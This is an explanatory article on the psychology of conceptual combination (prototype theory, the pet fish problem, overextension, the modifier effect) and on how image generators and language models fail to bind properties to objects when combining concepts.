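# Human conceptual combination and the compositional failures of generative models

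## What is conceptual combination, and how can a model get it wrong?

Conceptual combination is the mental process of forming a complex concept, such as "pet fish" or "peeled apple", from simpler ones. A concept here is the representation a person uses to sort, describe and reason about a kind of thing, or whatever does that job inside an AI model. Combining concepts lets a limited vocabulary cover an unlimited range of things, including things nobody has yet seen. Since the 1980s, psychologists have measured which properties of the simpler concepts carry over to the combination and which appear only in the combination. Image generators and language models also have to combine concepts when given a phrase, and some of their mistakes are easy to spot, such as putting the right colours on the wrong objects.

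"Peeled apple" will do as an example throughout. "Apple" is the head noun, which names the kind of thing, and "peeled" is the modifier, which changes or narrows it. The phrase comes from Springer and Murphy (1992), in *Feature Availability in Conceptual Combination*, who had people judge whether properties such as "round" and "white" were true of peeled apples. Three properties show what can happen:

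| Property | True of apples? | True of peeled things in general? | True of peeled apples? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| round | yes | no | yes | inherited |
| red | yes | no | no | cancelled |
| white | no | no | yes | emergent |

White is the odd one. As Estes and Glucksberg (1998), in *Contextual Activation of Features of Combined Concepts*, point out, neither apples nor peeled things in general are white. Someone might object that every apple is white under the skin, so the property was there all along. But the label depends on what people judge true of apples as they ordinarily think of them, and that means the outside. "Emergent" therefore describes people's judgements more than it describes fruit, and researchers have to collect those judgements. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, did so on a large scale in order to test language models. They used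 a language model to propose candidates and human annotators to label them, and ended with 8,201 properties that came from one of the parts, 2,501 emergent ones and 1,613 cancelled ones. (The proportions reflect how the team gathered candidates, so they are no guide to how often properties emerge in ordinary speech.)

These judgements depend on an idea of what a concept contains. Hampton and Jönsson (2012), in *Typicality and Compositionality*, review several decades of research that treats concepts as prototypes. A prototype is a weighted set of the properties that members of a category typically share and that distinguish them from other things. The prototype for "apple" might include being red, round and smooth and having seeds, though a green apple is still an apple. Typicality is how good an example of the concept people judge something to be. A robin, for instance, is a more typical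 bird than a penguin. Typicality differs from category membership, since an ostrich is a poor example of a bird but is clearly a bird, while it is unclear whether a carpet is furniture. Prototype theory explains both differences in typicality and unclear category boundaries by a single quantity, similarity to the prototype.

If concepts are prototypes, then combining two of them means building a new prototype from the old ones. Under the principle of compositionality, the meaning of the whole depends only on the meanings of the parts and how they are put together. For example, "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same words, but they differ in meaning because the words are arranged differently.

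Hampton and Jönsson argue that prototypes are compositional only in a weaker sense, in which the content of a combined concept depends on general knowledge as well as on the parts and their arrangement. For instance, people believe that pet birds live in cages, although neither pets nor birds typically do. They may remember birds they have seen in pet shops, or reason that an uncaged bird would not stay a pet for long. People also need general knowledge to resolve conflicts between concepts. Pets are warm and cuddly and fish are cold and slimy, but neither concept determines which properties a pet fish should lose. Similarly, inferring that a peeled apple is white requires knowing what is under the skin.

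The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed. He held that concepts are atoms without internal structure, which stay unchanged when they combine. On his view, the whiteness of peeled apples is a belief about them, not part of the concept. This view is attractive because it guarantees that a sport that is also a game is a sport, a rule people sometimes break when they judge by overall similarity. Hampton and Jönsson reply that prototypes could also follow this rule when people attend to the form of a phrase, so there is no need for a second kind of concept. They concede that a theory that relies too heavily on general knowledge would predict nothing, but they point to the predictions theirs does make.

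For testing models, the dispute is useful mainly because it separates two kinds of failure. A generator that swaps the colors of a red cube and a blue sphere has lost the arrangement of the parts, so it fails by the strict principle. One that draws a peeled apple with a glossy red surface may have the right parts in the right arrangement but lack the knowledge that peeling removes the skin.

### How a model handles a phrase

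The classic image generator is the diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. It turns a prompt into a picture roughly as follows.

1. A text encoder, itself a language model, turns each word of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers.
2. The diffusion model begins with pure noise and, over many steps, estimates and removes part of it.
3. At each step an operation called cross-attention compares every region of the unfinished image with every word's vector. Each region then draws most on the words that match it best.

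The weights a region gives to the words add up to one, so a region that draws more on "sphere" draws less on "cube". *CoBind* (Chen, Caldwell and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to steer this process, describes the words as competing for limited attention and space. It also notes that standard models have no explicit mechanism for recording which property belongs to which object. The vectors have to preserve the link between "red" and "cube", and when they don't, a colour can leak onto the neighbouring object.

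Image generators now use a wider range of designs. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) describes the move from early diffusion networks to diffusion transformers. It also covers autoregressive generators, which produce an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence, and unified systems, which both interpret and generate images. The three steps above therefore describe Stable Diffusion and its relatives fairly well, but the newest systems only roughly.

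Language models combine words by changing their vectors. The word "apple" enters the model with the same vector in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer an attention operation updates a word's vector with information from the words around it (in most models that write text, only from the words before it). After several layers, the vector for "apple" in "peeled apple" differs from the one in "rotten apple". This contextual vector is the nearest thing a language model has to a combined concept, and the model uses such vectors to predict the next word.

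*Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) examines how a text encoder combines concepts by having the diffusion model draw pictures from vectors taken partway through the encoder. In Deep Floyd, an open image generator with a 24-layer encoder, "a cow" was fully formed by layer 8 and "a yellow dolphin" by layer 16, but "a pink snail and an orange donut" came out right only at the last layer. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and the cake sat on the cloud only at the end. The paper calls the early stages a "bag of concepts", in which the parts are present but not yet arranged. The main results cover only prompts that the model eventually got right, and a diffusion model that normally receives finished vectors may not depict unfinished ones faithfully. Still, the order in which these features appear is informative,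 because an encoder that stopped early would produce much the same errors that users see.

### Four kinds of failure

A model can give a property to the wrong object, which is called a binding error. *FineGRAIN* (2025), a catalogue of the ways image generators fail, includes a prompt for a miniature red sheep driving a white car; drawing a white sheep in a red car would be a binding error. A model can also leave out an object, as when it draws only the cube for "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere". Or it can include every object but get the relation between them wrong. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a test made of deliberately hard prompts, describes a compass on a boat whose needle should point toward the setting sun. Generators usually render the light and textures well but point the needle somewhere else.

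The remaining kind of failure is a wrong inference about the combined thing. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ripe tomato squeezed tightly in a fist. The prompt does not mention juice, but the image should show it bursting out. Language models can make the same kind of error in text. Song and colleagues ask for an emergent property of "an apple on a toothpick". "Unstable" would be a good answer, but "delicious" would not, since apples are delicious anyway.

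Li and colleagues built their benchmark on nearly the same division, with separate categories for instances, attributes, relations and several types of reasoning. Their attribute category assigns many properties to a single subject, so it does not directly test for swaps between two objects. Across 38 image generators, they found that reasoning scores were well below composition scores. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists published scores for one of these generators, Qwen-Image, of 81.4 out of 100 for instances, 79.6 for attributes and 65.6 for relations, against an average of 49.3 for reasoning. The ranking among the first three is uncertain, because in the same paper's own evaluation Qwen-Image scored 78.0 for instances, 91.0 for attributes and 80.0 for relations.

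Generators also have trouble with counting and negation. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025) stresses that generators fail when they must handle these together with binding and spatial relations. Counting and negation fall outside the four kinds here because they have less to do with how two concepts merge.

These errors have become much rarer on simple prompts. Hu and colleagues report that scores on GenEval, a 2023 test with a few objects, colours and positions per prompt, have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90. But on their own 801 prompts, the best image generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met every hard requirement in only 23.9% of the tasks they could score.

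One of their experiments suggests that the kinds of failure differ. They had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5. The success rate rose from 6.5% to 55.8% on tasks where the generator must infer something the prompt leaves unstated, such as a set of dice that add up to a given sum. On spatial and 3D tasks, it fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. So the generator could often draw the result of an inference once the language model had spelled it out, but more explicit prompts did not help it with spatial tasks.

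### From a human finding to a prediction about a model

A result about people does not automatically apply to a diffusion model. The two work very differently, so predicting the model's behavior from human results requires a cause that operates in both. Three causes are plausible, and each could mislead researchers in a different way.

The most obvious reason people and image generators might make similar errors is that they learn from similar examples. People have mostly seen white sheep, and the captioned photographs used to train a generator mostly show white ones, so both should err toward the familiar. Marjit and colleagues report a similar pattern in 36 image generators, which struggled with binding particularly when a prompt called for sizes that contradict experience. They reasonably infer that the generators rely on learned expectations, but the scores came from a vision-language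 model, which could have distorted them if it had learned the same expectations.

A second possible cause is a shared limit on representing several things at once. People can keep track of only so many objects, and words compete in a model's cross-attention, so errors should increase as a prompt gets more crowded. But crowded images would contain more errors even without such a limit. If a generator colours each object correctly 95% of the time, regardless of what else is in the picture, it will colour every object correctly in about 90% of images with two objects and about 60% of images with ten. Evidence for a limit would be a rise in the error rate per object as prompts include more objects.

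World knowledge is the third. If people associate pet birds with cages because they know about pet birds, a model that has absorbed the same knowledge should do so too. But it might also do so because "pet bird" and "cage" often occur together in its training text, in which case it would be recalling a familiar phrase rather than combining concepts. Song and colleagues guarded against this by choosing unfamiliar phrases. In a large collection of books, a typical pair of words from their phrases occurs together about half as often as chance would predict. A typical pair from the two-word entries in ConceptNet, a standard database of common concepts, occurs together about 55 times as often as chance would predict.

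Few studies have directly tested predictions of this sort, most of which are inferences from human data. Even when a model clearly matches a prediction, it can do so for the wrong reason. For example, Springer and Murphy found that people confirm that peeled apples are white more easily than that they are round. An image generator has no comparable reaction time, since it normally runs a set number of steps whatever the prompt. A researcher might instead use the method of Toker and colleagues to find the encoder layer at which each property first becomes visible, and predict that white appears before round. That prediction could easily come true in Deep Floyd for a reason unrelated to apples, because colours often appear before objects when its prompts describe two coloured objects. In Stable Diffusion the objects appear first, so the prediction could fail for a reason equally unrelated to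 apples.

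## How do people judge what belongs to a combined concept?

In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out that a guppy, a small aquarium fish, seems a very good example of a pet fish even though it is an odd pet and an odd fish. People can't stroke it as they would a typical pet, and they don't eat it. The pet fish problem, as this became known, counted against the simplest way of extending prototype theory to combinations, which was to calculate how well something fits "pet fish" from how well it fits "pet" and "fish" separately.

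The calculation came from fuzzy logic, in which a thing can belong to a category to any degree from 0 to 1. Under its minimum rule, the degree to which something is both A and B is the lower of its scores for A and B. If a guppy scores 0.3 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish, the rule gives it 0.3 as a pet fish, though intuitively it belongs near the top of the scale. The rule makes sense for truth, since "p and q" should never be truer than "p" alone, but typicality seems to work differently.

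No formula that uses only an item's scores on the separate concepts can explain how people judge combined ones. Hampton and Jönsson recount another example from Osherson and Smith, a shape halfway between a circle and a square. It is as good a circle as it is a square, but it is a much better "round square" than "round circle". A formula that used only its scores for "round", "circle" and "square" would rate it the same on both, because its "circle" and "square" scores are equal. People must be using what the concepts contain as well as how well the shape fits each one.

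Hampton and Jönsson credit Gert Storms and colleagues with discovering that the guppy itself does not show the effect, but add that many other items do. For example, *Combining Prototypes* (Smith, Osherson and colleagues, 1988) reports that people rate a red apple as more typical of "red apple" than of "apple", and that the gap between "brown apple" and "apple" is even larger for a brown apple.

The minimum rule has some support. *Contextualizing concepts using a mathematical generalization of the quantum formalism* (2013) cites a finding by Storms and colleagues that a weighted and recalibrated version of the rule explains much of the variation in typicality ratings, even for combinations that show the effect. *Prototype theory and compositionality* (Kamp and Partee, 1995) argues that some of the trouble may lie with fuzzy logic rather than with prototypes. Fuzzy logic goes wrong even with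 a single concept. If something is a fish to degree 0.5, it is also a non-fish to degree 0.5, so the minimum rule makes it a "fish that is not a fish" to degree 0.5.

### Overextension

Osherson and Smith concluded that typicality and membership are separate. A guppy can be a better example of a pet fish than of a fish, but it is a pet fish only if it is both a pet and a fish. The typicality effect is therefore compatible with logic, provided that people follow this rule when they judge membership.

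People often accept an item as a member of a combined category while denying that it belongs to one of the two categories being combined. Psychologists call this overextension. James Hampton found it in experiments in the late 1980s, in which participants judged whether items belonged to each of two categories and later whether they belonged to the combination. Hampton (1996), in *Conjunctions of Visually Based Categories*, recalls that a majority of the participants who had called chess a game but not a sport later accepted it as one of the "sports which are games". Aerts (2008), in *Quantum Structure in Cognition*, reproduces data showing a similar effect for the cuckoo. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants gave it a membership of 1 as a bird, 0.575 as a pet, and 0.842 as a "bird and pet".

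A logical person who has changed their mind about chess since last week would also look inconsistent. *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?* (Chater, Lyon and Myers, 1990) shows that if people apply the logical rule but revise some earlier verdicts at random, overextensions should be exactly as common as underextensions, in which someone accepts both parts and rejects the combination. Chater, Lyon and Myers then repeated Hampton's experiment with eight people, who rated 16 items for each of six pairs of categories, with a week between the single categories and the combinations. Overextensions made up 15.6% of the responses and underextensions only 2.9%. The effect persisted when participants judged membership alone, without rating typicality, and when they had more response options.

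Overextension seems to require vague categories. Hampton and Jönsson point out that a bachelor doctor must be both unmarried and medically qualified, so a married man doesn't count, however skilled a doctor he is. The replication hints at the same pattern. Of the twelve overextensions for the pair "bird" and "pet", eleven were things a participant had called a bird but not a pet, such as the cuckoo. The twelfth was a mynah bird that a participant had classed as neither. Nobody accepted something as both after calling it a pet but not a bird, presumably because people are fairly sure what a bird is.

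Hampton also tested pictures, because the wording of the items might have caused the overextension. "Chess" covers both a casual game at home and a world championship, so participants might think of one when judging "sport" and of the other when judging "sport which is a game". One set of pictures showed letters whose shape ranged in small steps from H to A and whose colour ranged from blue to green. The other showed cartoon faces that ranged from happy to sad and from intelligent to stupid. Participants overextended with both sets, and more with the faces. A blue A has no obvious emergent properties, so the effect does not depend on those either.

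### Which part counts for more?

The ratings follow a simple pattern. If *a* and *b* are an item's average membership ratings in the two categories, its membership in the combination is close to

*w*₀ + *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *w*₃*ab*

where the four weights come from a regression, that is, from fitting the formula to the ratings. The last term, the product, allows the effect of one membership to depend on the other. Hampton and Jönsson report that this formula accounted for 90 to 95% of the variance in membership of the combination.

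That figure is high partly because the lists contained clear members of both categories and clear members of neither, on which almost any rule would agree. The formula also describes averages, and Hampton (2014), in *Conceptual combination*, notes that each average came from just ten participants. The weights are more interesting than the overall fit because they are unequal in two ways.

Word order affects what people include in a combined concept because the modifier carries more weight than the head noun. In "sports which are games", "sports" is the head noun and "games" is the modifier. In the replication, which used a scale from −3 to +3, items rated −2 for the head noun and +3 for the modifier averaged +0.47 for the combination, so on balance people counted them as members. Items rated +3 for the head noun and −2 for the modifier averaged −0.79, so on balance people excluded them. People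 should therefore accept chess more readily as a sport which is a game than as a game which is a sport.

Some concepts also carry more weight than others wherever they appear in the phrase, an effect researchers call concept dominance. The cause isn't settled, but Hampton and Jönsson mention evidence that smaller categories dominate larger ones, and a suggestion that the more coherent category dominates. The concepts that dominate judgements of membership also dominate judgements of which properties the combination has, so the cause probably affects how people build the combined concept.

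### Pooling the properties

Hampton's explanation is the composite-prototype model, in which people merge the two concepts before judging whether an item belongs. They pool the properties of both concepts and weight each property by its average importance to the two. A property that is necessary or impossible for either concept remains so for the combination. People then judge an item by its similarity to this new prototype, without checking the two original categories separately.

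An example with invented properties shows how this can include chess. Suppose something is a game if it has at least two of three properties: rules, a winner, and being played for fun. Suppose it is a sport if it has at least two of these: physical effort, special clothing, and tournaments. Pooling gives six properties. Since each concept requires two out of three, four out of six seems a natural standard for the combination. Chess has all three game properties and one sport property. It has too few sport properties to be a sport, but its extra game property makes up for this in the pooled count, so it passes as a sport which is a game with four out of six.

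Six properties that an item can have or lack give 64 possible items. Sixteen of them qualify as both a game and a sport. The pooled rule admits all sixteen, plus six more that have three properties of one concept but only one of the other. So this version of the rule produces overextension but no underextension.

But the result depends on the standard. If people required five of the six properties, the rule would admit only seven items, all members of both categories, and would wrongly exclude nine. Hampton acknowledges that judging by a merged prototype predicts inconsistency but not, by itself, its direction. The account therefore also needs a reason why people's standard stays low.

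Chater and colleagues propose that people deliberately relax the standard as a phrase combines more categories, because in real life we often have to settle for the best available match to several requirements. They tested this with combinations of three categories and found more overextension than with two. But pooling with a fixed standard predicts the same result. With three such concepts and a requirement of six properties out of nine, 66 of the 130 admitted items fail at least one concept, compared with six of 22 for two concepts. The experiment therefore supports both explanations.

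Pooling alone does not explain the pet fish effect, because an average can't exceed both of the numbers that go into it. An item can fit the combination better than either part only if the combination loses or gains properties. Pets are affectionate and people eat fish, but pet fish aren't affectionate and people don't eat them, so an aquarium fish fits "pet fish" better than it fits "pet" or "fish". Cases like this are much rarer than overextension. In the replication, an item's rating for the combination exceeded its ratings for both parts only 3% of the time.

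### The argument that concepts cannot be prototypes

Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The Red Herring and the Pet Fish*, drew a much more radical conclusion from the puzzle, that concepts are not prototypes. They argued that people can understand an unlimited number of new phrases, and that the best explanation is that concepts are compositional, so people can work out each new phrase from its parts. But prototypes are not compositional, because nothing in the prototypes for "pet" and "fish" yields the one for "pet fish". They added that many complex concepts, such as "non-cat", have no prototype at all.

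Hampton and Jönsson accept the premise about prototypes because they already think general knowledge plays a part in combining concepts, and they treat the pet fish as another example of its role. They reply to the non-cat example that psychologists never claimed every concept has a prototype. The square root of −1 surely lacks one. "Not a cat" does gain typical examples in a context such as choosing a pet.

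This defends prototypes as an account of how people judge, but it leaves open what guarantees that people can understand a phrase they haven't heard before. If general knowledge enters every combination, two people who share the parts and the grammar could still end up with different concepts. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Review of Jerry A. Fodor's Concepts Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong*, suggest that a prototype might be only one component of a concept, alongside a core that fixes what the concept refers to. Only the cores would then need to combine strictly, and they could even be Fodor's own atoms. Laurence and Margolis also note that Fodor's theory explains simple and complex concepts by different rules, so he can hardly insist that a combination of prototypes must itself have a prototype.

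The premise that prototypes don't compose is also disputable. Osherson and Smith's argument rules out formulas that use only an item's scores, but a formula can use the full content of the concepts. *A Compositional Explanation of the Pet Fish Phenomenon* (2015) represents "fish" as a vector and "pet", when it modifies another noun, as a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. Multiplying the two gives a vector for "pet fish". This reproduces the effect from the parts and the grammar alone, using similarity between vectors as the measure of typicality. It shows only that such a system can work, since somebody still has to supply a matrix that contains the right facts about pets.

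### Quantum models

The physicist Diederik Aerts and his collaborators describe the same ratings with the mathematics of quantum theory, because the ratings break the rules of ordinary probability. Under those rules, a thing cannot be more likely to be both a bird and a pet than to be a pet. *Context and Interference Effects in the Combinations of Natural Concepts* (2016) reports that much of Hampton's data fits no single classical probability model.

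Aerts, Broekaert and colleagues (2012), in *The Guppy Effect as Interference*, work through 16 household items. From Hampton's typicality ratings they estimated how likely people would be to pick each item as a good example of furniture, of household appliances, and of both. If *a* and *b* are the first two probabilities, the model gives the third as

½(*a* + *b*) + *c*√(*ab*) cos *φ*

The first term is a plain average. The second is an interference term, which raises or lowers the average the way overlapping waves reinforce or cancel each other. For a TV, *a* is 0.065 and *b* is 0.092, which average about 0.079. The estimate for both was 0.099, so the interference term must be about 0.02.

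The model gets this right because the researchers chose the angle *φ* separately for each item to make the formula match. With a free number per item, a close fit says little, and the formula cannot predict the rating of a seventeenth item. The useful finding is that the plain average did better than the minimum, with correlations of 0.899 and 0.795 with the actual estimates. (They also report that the average was off by only 0.011 per item and the minimum by 0.026, but that comparison is unfair. The estimates for the combination must add up to 1, while the 16 minimums add up to about 0.59, so the minimum had to miss by about 0.026 on average whatever people said.)

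In his reply, Hampton criticizes the quantum models for treating typicality and membership as one quantity, and for treating averages from ten people as if they were physical measurements. But he sees no conflict between the two accounts and hopes that researchers can tie the quantum parameters to measurable properties. Until then, the composite prototype explains more, because it identifies the properties that lead people to include chess in the combined concept.

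### What a model should do if it blends prototypes

A language model or vision-language model that combines concepts by pooling their properties should overextend too, at least where both categories are vague. One concept should also dominate, whatever the word order. Ratings of the cuckoo can help tell the alternatives apart. People rated it 0.842 as a "bird and pet". Given the human ratings for "bird" and "pet" separately, a model that follows the minimum rule would give 0.575, and one that averages would give about 0.79.

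No study seems to have tested this by collecting all three ratings from a model. The benchmark by Song and colleagues covers properties, not membership. The closest test is probably *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024), which asked language models whether an "adjective noun" is still a "noun", such as whether a homemade cat is a cat. When the context settled the answer, the larger, newer models tested agreed closely with people. Without context, even models with 70 billion parameters matched the spread of human ratings on at most 75% of the items, and they did worst where people disagreed with one another. Overextension should occur in such vague cases, which is a reason to collect the ratings rather than assume the answer. The models tested are also more than two years old.

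*Meaningless is better* (2024) offers indirect evidence about the logic of combinations. It examines the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that a woman described as outspoken and bright is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. One proposed explanation is that people average the two probabilities, much as they seem to average memberships. The paper found that replacing suggestive words with meaningless ones improved language models' logical reasoning. Hampton and Jönsson expect something similar of people, who readily agree that a flug which is also a loki is a flug, because they can judge the statement only by its form.

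To test a model much as the human experiments tested people, a researcher could ask it, in separate conversations, whether each item is an A, whether it is a B, and whether it is an A which is B, and record the probability of "yes" each time. The ratings for the parts should come from the model itself. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) notes that earlier studies found only moderate agreement between models and people on typicality within single categories, so using human ratings for the parts would confuse this disagreement with errors in combining concepts. Pairs of sharply defined concepts would serve as a control, because a model that accepts a married doctor as a bachelor doctor probably just answers "yes" too readily to long phrases.

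The guppy would be a poor item for testing models trained on web text. *Testing Quantum Models of Conjunction Fallacy on the World Wide Web* (2016) used Google page counts to estimate the probability of "guppy" at 0.222 given "pet fish", but less than 0.001 given "pet" or "fish". Some of those pages may well be about the guppy puzzle itself. A model could therefore rate the guppy as an excellent pet fish from word associations alone, and so show the guppy effect even though people don't show it for guppies.

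Hampton's letters and faces could be used to test vision-language models with little change. A researcher could show a model a bluish shape partway between an H and an A and ask whether it is blue, whether it is an A, and whether it is a blue A. The researcher can vary the shapes in steps as small as necessary, and few captions in the training data will describe them.

Image generators already give some evidence on dominance. *FreeBlend* (2025), which blends two concepts into one picture, finds that close concepts merge smoothly, while distant ones, such as an airplane and a bird, often produce an image of one with traces of the other. But dominance in a generator may depend more on the order of the concepts than on their content. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared four blending methods and found that two favoured whichever prompt came first. A third,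 which averages the two prompts' vectors, ignores order by design. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) reports that when a prompt lists several objects, generators also favour the first and tend to leave out later ones.

The text encoder is one likely source of this bias. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) studied CLIP, an image-caption matching model whose text encoder many generators have used. Adding a few copies of an empty sentence before a caption made CLIP worse at matching the caption with the right image, which suggests that the encoder gives the most weight to the opening words. People, by contrast, give more weight to the second noun in "sports which are games". A test of dominance therefore needs every pair in both orders, and only a preference for the same concept in both orders would resemble the human effect.

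## When does a modified concept keep the properties of its noun?

"Sports which are games" combines two concepts, each with many properties. An adjective like "blue" contributes far fewer, so "blue apple" ought to be easier to work out. In 1988, Edward Smith, Daniel Osherson and colleagues proposed the selective modification model for such adjective-noun phrases.

The model represents a concept as a set of dimensions, such as colour, shape and taste. Each dimension has its usual values and a weight, which determines how much the dimension counts when people judge typicality. Adding "blue" to "apple" changes only the colour dimension. Its value becomes blue and its weight goes up, so colour matters more to whether something is a typical blue apple than to whether it is a typical apple. The other dimensions keep their default values, so a blue apple is still round and has peel and seeds.

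*The modifier effect in within-category induction* (Jönsson and Hampton, 2011) describes two exceptions that Smith and colleagues allowed. The first covers familiar phrases, such as "cooking apple". British people already know that cooking apples are larger and less sweet than other apples, so they don't need to work it out. The second covers modifiers that conflict with the noun's other properties. A glass apple has no peel and isn't crunchy, and a rotten apple isn't crisp. "Blue apple" fits neither exception, so people should find "Blue apples are round" exactly as believable as "Apples are round".

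### The modifier effect

*Why stereotypes don't even make good defaults* (Connolly, Fodor and colleagues, 2007) found that people don't assume by default that a modified concept keeps the typical properties of its noun. The researchers wrote four versions of each of 40 sentences stating a typical property of a familiar kind. Participants rated how likely sentences were to be true, on a scale from 1 to 10. Jönsson and Hampton repeated the experiment with 29 students and got very similar average ratings.

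| Version | Example | Original rating | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modifier | Ducks have webbed feet | 8.36 | 8.31 |
| Typical modifier | Quacking ducks have webbed feet | 7.71 | 7.51 |
| Atypical modifier | Baby ducks have webbed feet | 6.91 | 6.59 |
| Two atypical modifiers | Baby Peruvian ducks have webbed feet | 6.48 | 6.27 |

This drop is called the modifier effect. Every successive drop was statistically significant in the original data, but in the replication the second atypical modifier made no reliable difference. No participant saw two versions of the same sentence, and filler sentences disguised the purpose.

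The researchers chose atypical modifiers with no obvious bearing on the property. For instance, whether a cellar is dry doesn't affect whether it is dark. The ducks are a less clean example, since a baby animal may lack features its parents have. The researchers concluded that people do not assume, even by default, that a combined concept inherits the typical properties of its noun. This fits Fodor's view that concepts stay unchanged when they combine. They also thought that inheriting by default would be a bad strategy, because all anyone knows about a Lithuanian strawberry is that it is a strawberry and has something to do with Lithuania.

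The lower ratings for atypical modifiers are consistent with logic, because most ravens could be black even if jungle ravens were green. The ratings for typical modifiers are harder to justify. Nearly all ravens have feathers, so the proportion of feathered ravens that are black must be almost the same as the proportion of all ravens that are black. A belief about proportions can't explain why "quacking" or "feathered" lowers the rating by more than half a point.

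People also show the effect when it violates logic. Jönsson and Hampton (2007), in *On prototypes as defaults*, report that participants who had a preference found "All strawberries have seeds" more likely than "All Lithuanian strawberries have seeds", even though the second must be true if the first is. Replacing "all" with "every single" or "100% of" didn't remove the effect. Jönsson and Hampton compare this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and suggest that in both cases people judge by similarity to a prototype.

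### Do people still start from the noun?

Jönsson and Hampton gave 40 students the plain and modified versions of each sentence side by side and asked which was more likely, or whether they were equally likely. "Equally likely" was the most common answer for every type of modifier, at 69% for typical modifiers and 60 to 62% for atypical ones. When students did choose between a plain sentence and an atypically modified one, they chose the plain one about 95% of the time. So people seem to carry the property over unchanged most of the time. But this method could miss small differences, since someone who would have rated the sentences 8 and 7 might call them equally likely.

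The students then had to explain their choices. The most common reason for preferring the plain sentence (45% of explanations) was that the modifier was pointless. One student wrote that all penguins are flightless, so the sentence could just say that penguins live in cold climates. This makes the longer sentence odd but doesn't really give a reason to doubt it, and several students added that they could have answered "equally likely". The pointlessness of the modifier accounts for nearly all of the effect with typical modifiers.

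Another 19% of the explanations drew on knowledge about the particular combination. One student thought that edible catfish probably have no whiskers because nobody could eat them like that. Only 14% expressed plain uncertainty, such as the thought that Brazil could have black doves. A few students reversed the sentence, doubting that uncomfortable sofas are found in living rooms because most living-room sofas are comfortable. People don't always know why they gave an answer, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the causes.

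Jönsson and Hampton also looked at whether the properties people find most believable of ducks stay the most believable of baby ducks, as they should if people start from the noun and then apply a discount. Across the 40 sentences, the ratings with and without a modifier correlated at 0.41 for one atypical modifier and 0.42 for two. For typical modifiers the correlation was 0.26, which was not significant. The ratings had an estimated reliability of only about 0.6, which limits how high these correlations could be, so the underlying relationship is stronger than 0.4 suggests.

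That is good evidence against the idea that a modifier erases what people believe about the noun. As Jönsson and Hampton concede, it doesn't refute Connolly and colleagues, because people could combine two bare concepts first, consult what they know about ducks afterwards, and still give the same ratings. The two sides disagree about when people use the prototype, which ratings can't show.

Jönsson and Hampton also point out that the selective modification model doesn't strictly predict equal ratings. The weights are relative, so if one goes up the others must go down. Suppose that colour, shape, taste and texture each have a quarter of the weight in "apple". If "blue" doubles the weight of colour, colour has 40% and each of the others 20%. If people's confidence in a property follows its weight, they should be a little less sure that blue apples are round. But "red" raises the weight of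 colour just as much as "blue" does, so the model predicts the same drop for red apples, whereas people show a smaller drop for typical modifiers than for atypical ones.

Hampton's own composite prototype, which averages the importance of a property across both concepts, has a similar problem. "Runs fast" should matter less for Namibian zebras than for zebras, because Namibian things aren't especially fast. Striped things aren't especially fast either, yet people are more confident that striped zebras run fast than that Namibian zebras do.

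### Doubts about unfamiliar kinds

Hampton, Passanisi and Jönsson (2010), in *The modifier effect and property mutability*, ran six experiments to look for the cause of the modifier effect. They first distinguished central properties from mutable ones. Being black is a mutable property of ravens, because it is easy to imagine a brown raven that is otherwise normal. Having wings is central, because a raven without wings couldn't fly, roost in trees or find its usual food. If people build "jungle raven" out of the raven prototype, the modifier should mainly reduce their confidence that the bird is black. They should stay more confident that it has wings, because having wings is linked to its other properties.

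People were more confident overall about central properties than non-central ones, but an atypical modifier lowered their ratings of each by about 1.5 points out of 10.

The researchers then added statements about category membership, such as "Jungle ravens are birds". On any theory of concepts, someone who is sure that jungle ravens are ravens should also be sure that they are birds. But the ratings for these statements fell about as much as the others. In another experiment, participants chose between the labels "necessary", "important", "replaceable" and "not true". They called statements like "Roosters are birds" necessary 63% of the time, compared with 47% for statements like "Stupid roosters are birds".

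People apparently doubted that the phrases meant what they seemed to mean. A "jungle raven" might be a nickname for something other than a raven, and odd sentences about unfamiliar animals did little to reassure them. Two results support this explanation. When participants had rated the plain sentence earlier in the booklet, the modifier effect shrank from 1.43 points to 0.53. And in the last experiment, some of the 80 participants read a short passage about each kind before rating it, such as one on how Tibetan pigeons nest and raise their young. The passages never mentioned the properties being rated. Among these participants, the modifier lowered ratings of category membership by only 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 among those who read no passage. For mutable properties, the drop was nearly the same in the two groups (0.8 and 0.9).

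This last experiment is only suggestive, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant when tested directly, and the group that read the passages also expected a memory test. Still, the results would make sense if the modifier effect had two sources. The larger would be doubt about whether the phrase names a real subtype of the noun. The smaller would remain after a little context removed that doubt, and would affect the properties that could easily be different, as prototype theories predicted.

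### Adjectives that can remove membership

Sometimes people are right to doubt that a modified noun still names the same kind of thing. Poison ivy isn't an ivy, and a counterfeit dollar isn't a dollar. Linguists traditionally call adjectives like "fake", "counterfeit" and "false" privative, because they take the thing out of the noun's category, and adjectives like "homemade" and "tiny" subsective, because they pick out a subset of it. The selective modification model explains little about privative adjectives, since a concept like apple has no fakeness dimension for "fake" to set.

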